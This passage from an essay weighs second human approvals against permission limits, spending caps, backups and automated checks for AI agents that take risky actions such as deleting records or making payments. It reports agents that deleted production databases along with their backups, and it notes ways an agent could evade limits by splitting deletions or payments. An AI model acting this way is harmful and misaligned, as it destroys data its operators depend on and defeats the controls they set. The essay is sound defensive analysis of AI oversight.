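A second approval reduces the loss from bad actions only by the share the second person catches. Other measures can reduce the number of bad actions or the harm each one does, and they take little time per request.

Tighter permissions make some actions impossible, whether or not anyone notices a problem. If the agent's account can delete at most 500 rows at a time, the database would allow the engineer's command to remove 300 test accounts but reject the same command if it matched 4,300. The agent must not be able to raise the limit or split one deletion into nine, and somebody has to handle the occasional large deletion that is legitimate.

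Spending limits work the same way for payments. A limit of $10,000 would stop the clerk's $48,000 payment on a $4,800 invoice, but not a $4,800 payment to the wrong supplier. The daily total also needs a limit, since an agent could otherwise get around the first one by making many small payments.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss from each bad one. In the example above, a second approval of the riskiest 100 actions breaks even when the average loss from a bad action is about 20 hours. If the company can restore deleted accounts in an afternoon, the second approval is no longer worth the ten minutes it takes. Backups have to be kept where the agent can't reach them. At PocketOS the agent deleted the backups along with the database, and Alexey Grigorev's automatic snapshots disappeared with his course platform. Backups also can't undo a payment or an email containing customers' private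 data.

Automated checks are a more direct alternative to a second approver. In Anthropic's study, the AI check blocked 88% of the dangerous commands that human testers had approved. If a company's check did as well on the three bad actions that the engineer misses each month, about 0.36 a month would remain. A colleague who reviewed all 1,000 requests and still stopped 35% of the remainder would then spend about 1,300 hours for each bad action he stopped. If he reviewed only the riskiest 100, he would still spend about 165 hours for each. He would probably stop less than 35%, because the check would leave him the hardest cases.

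This makes a strong case for trying the automated measures first. The case is weaker for subtle mistakes, because the commands in Anthropic's study were plainly dangerous, while the command to delete accounts with no login date was not. A fixed rule also fails every time on whatever its author didn't foresee, whereas two people may judge the same action differently. EDPS argues that human oversight should not excuse deploying a defective system, and the same applies to a second approver. A company that gives an agent far more access than it needs, then relies on two tired people to catch its mistakes, would do better to restrict the access.

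### When a person is still worth the time

Some actions are too rare for the company to write or test a good automated rule for them. Merging two customer databases, for example, may happen once in five years. Having a second person review such actions takes little time, because even four hours on each of ten actions is only a week's work. Approvers are also less likely to approve out of habit when they see so few requests.

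Irreversible actions justify a human reviewer for a different reason, which is that the company can't reduce the loss afterwards. If permanently deleting the accounts would lose the company 1,000 hours, a second approval with a conditional catch rate of 35% saves more time on average than the ten minutes it takes, even when only about one such request in 600 is bad.

A person can also help when AI systems share the same errors. In one of Wang's comparisons, people are wrong 20% of the time and agents 10%, and a person costs four times as much as an agent. If the agents' errors are independent, the best arrangement within the budget is seven agents and no people. If the agents always make the same errors, extra agents don't help, and the best arrangement has a person propose an answer, an agent check it blind, and a second person settle any disagreement. That group is wrong 7.2% of the time,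 compared with 10% for an agent alone. This advantage depends on Wang's assumption that the people make different mistakes from the agents and from each other.

The calculation doesn't work for contested actions. Suppose an agent proposes to close the accounts of customers it suspects of fraud. Two reasonable people can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much suspicion is enough, so there may be no agreed list of bad actions from which to compute a catch rate. An automated check would apply one answer to everyone. A second person, preferably from a team with different priorities, can reveal the disagreement before customers lose their accounts. EDPS says reviewers need some criteria for judging decisions like these. It also describes researcher Johann Laux's proposal for collective decisions, which can reduce the effect of one person's bias but don't guarantee more competence.

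Customers will also want someone who can explain the decision and change it. This is a good reason to keep a person only if that person had a real chance to refuse. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

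The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. A second approver can make this worse, since each approver can say the other was responsible. The company can avoid this by recording what each person is responsible for. The engineer could be responsible for whether the accounts should be deleted, and her colleague for whether the command deletes only those accounts. Whoever decided to give the agent permission to delete them should also be held responsible for that decision.
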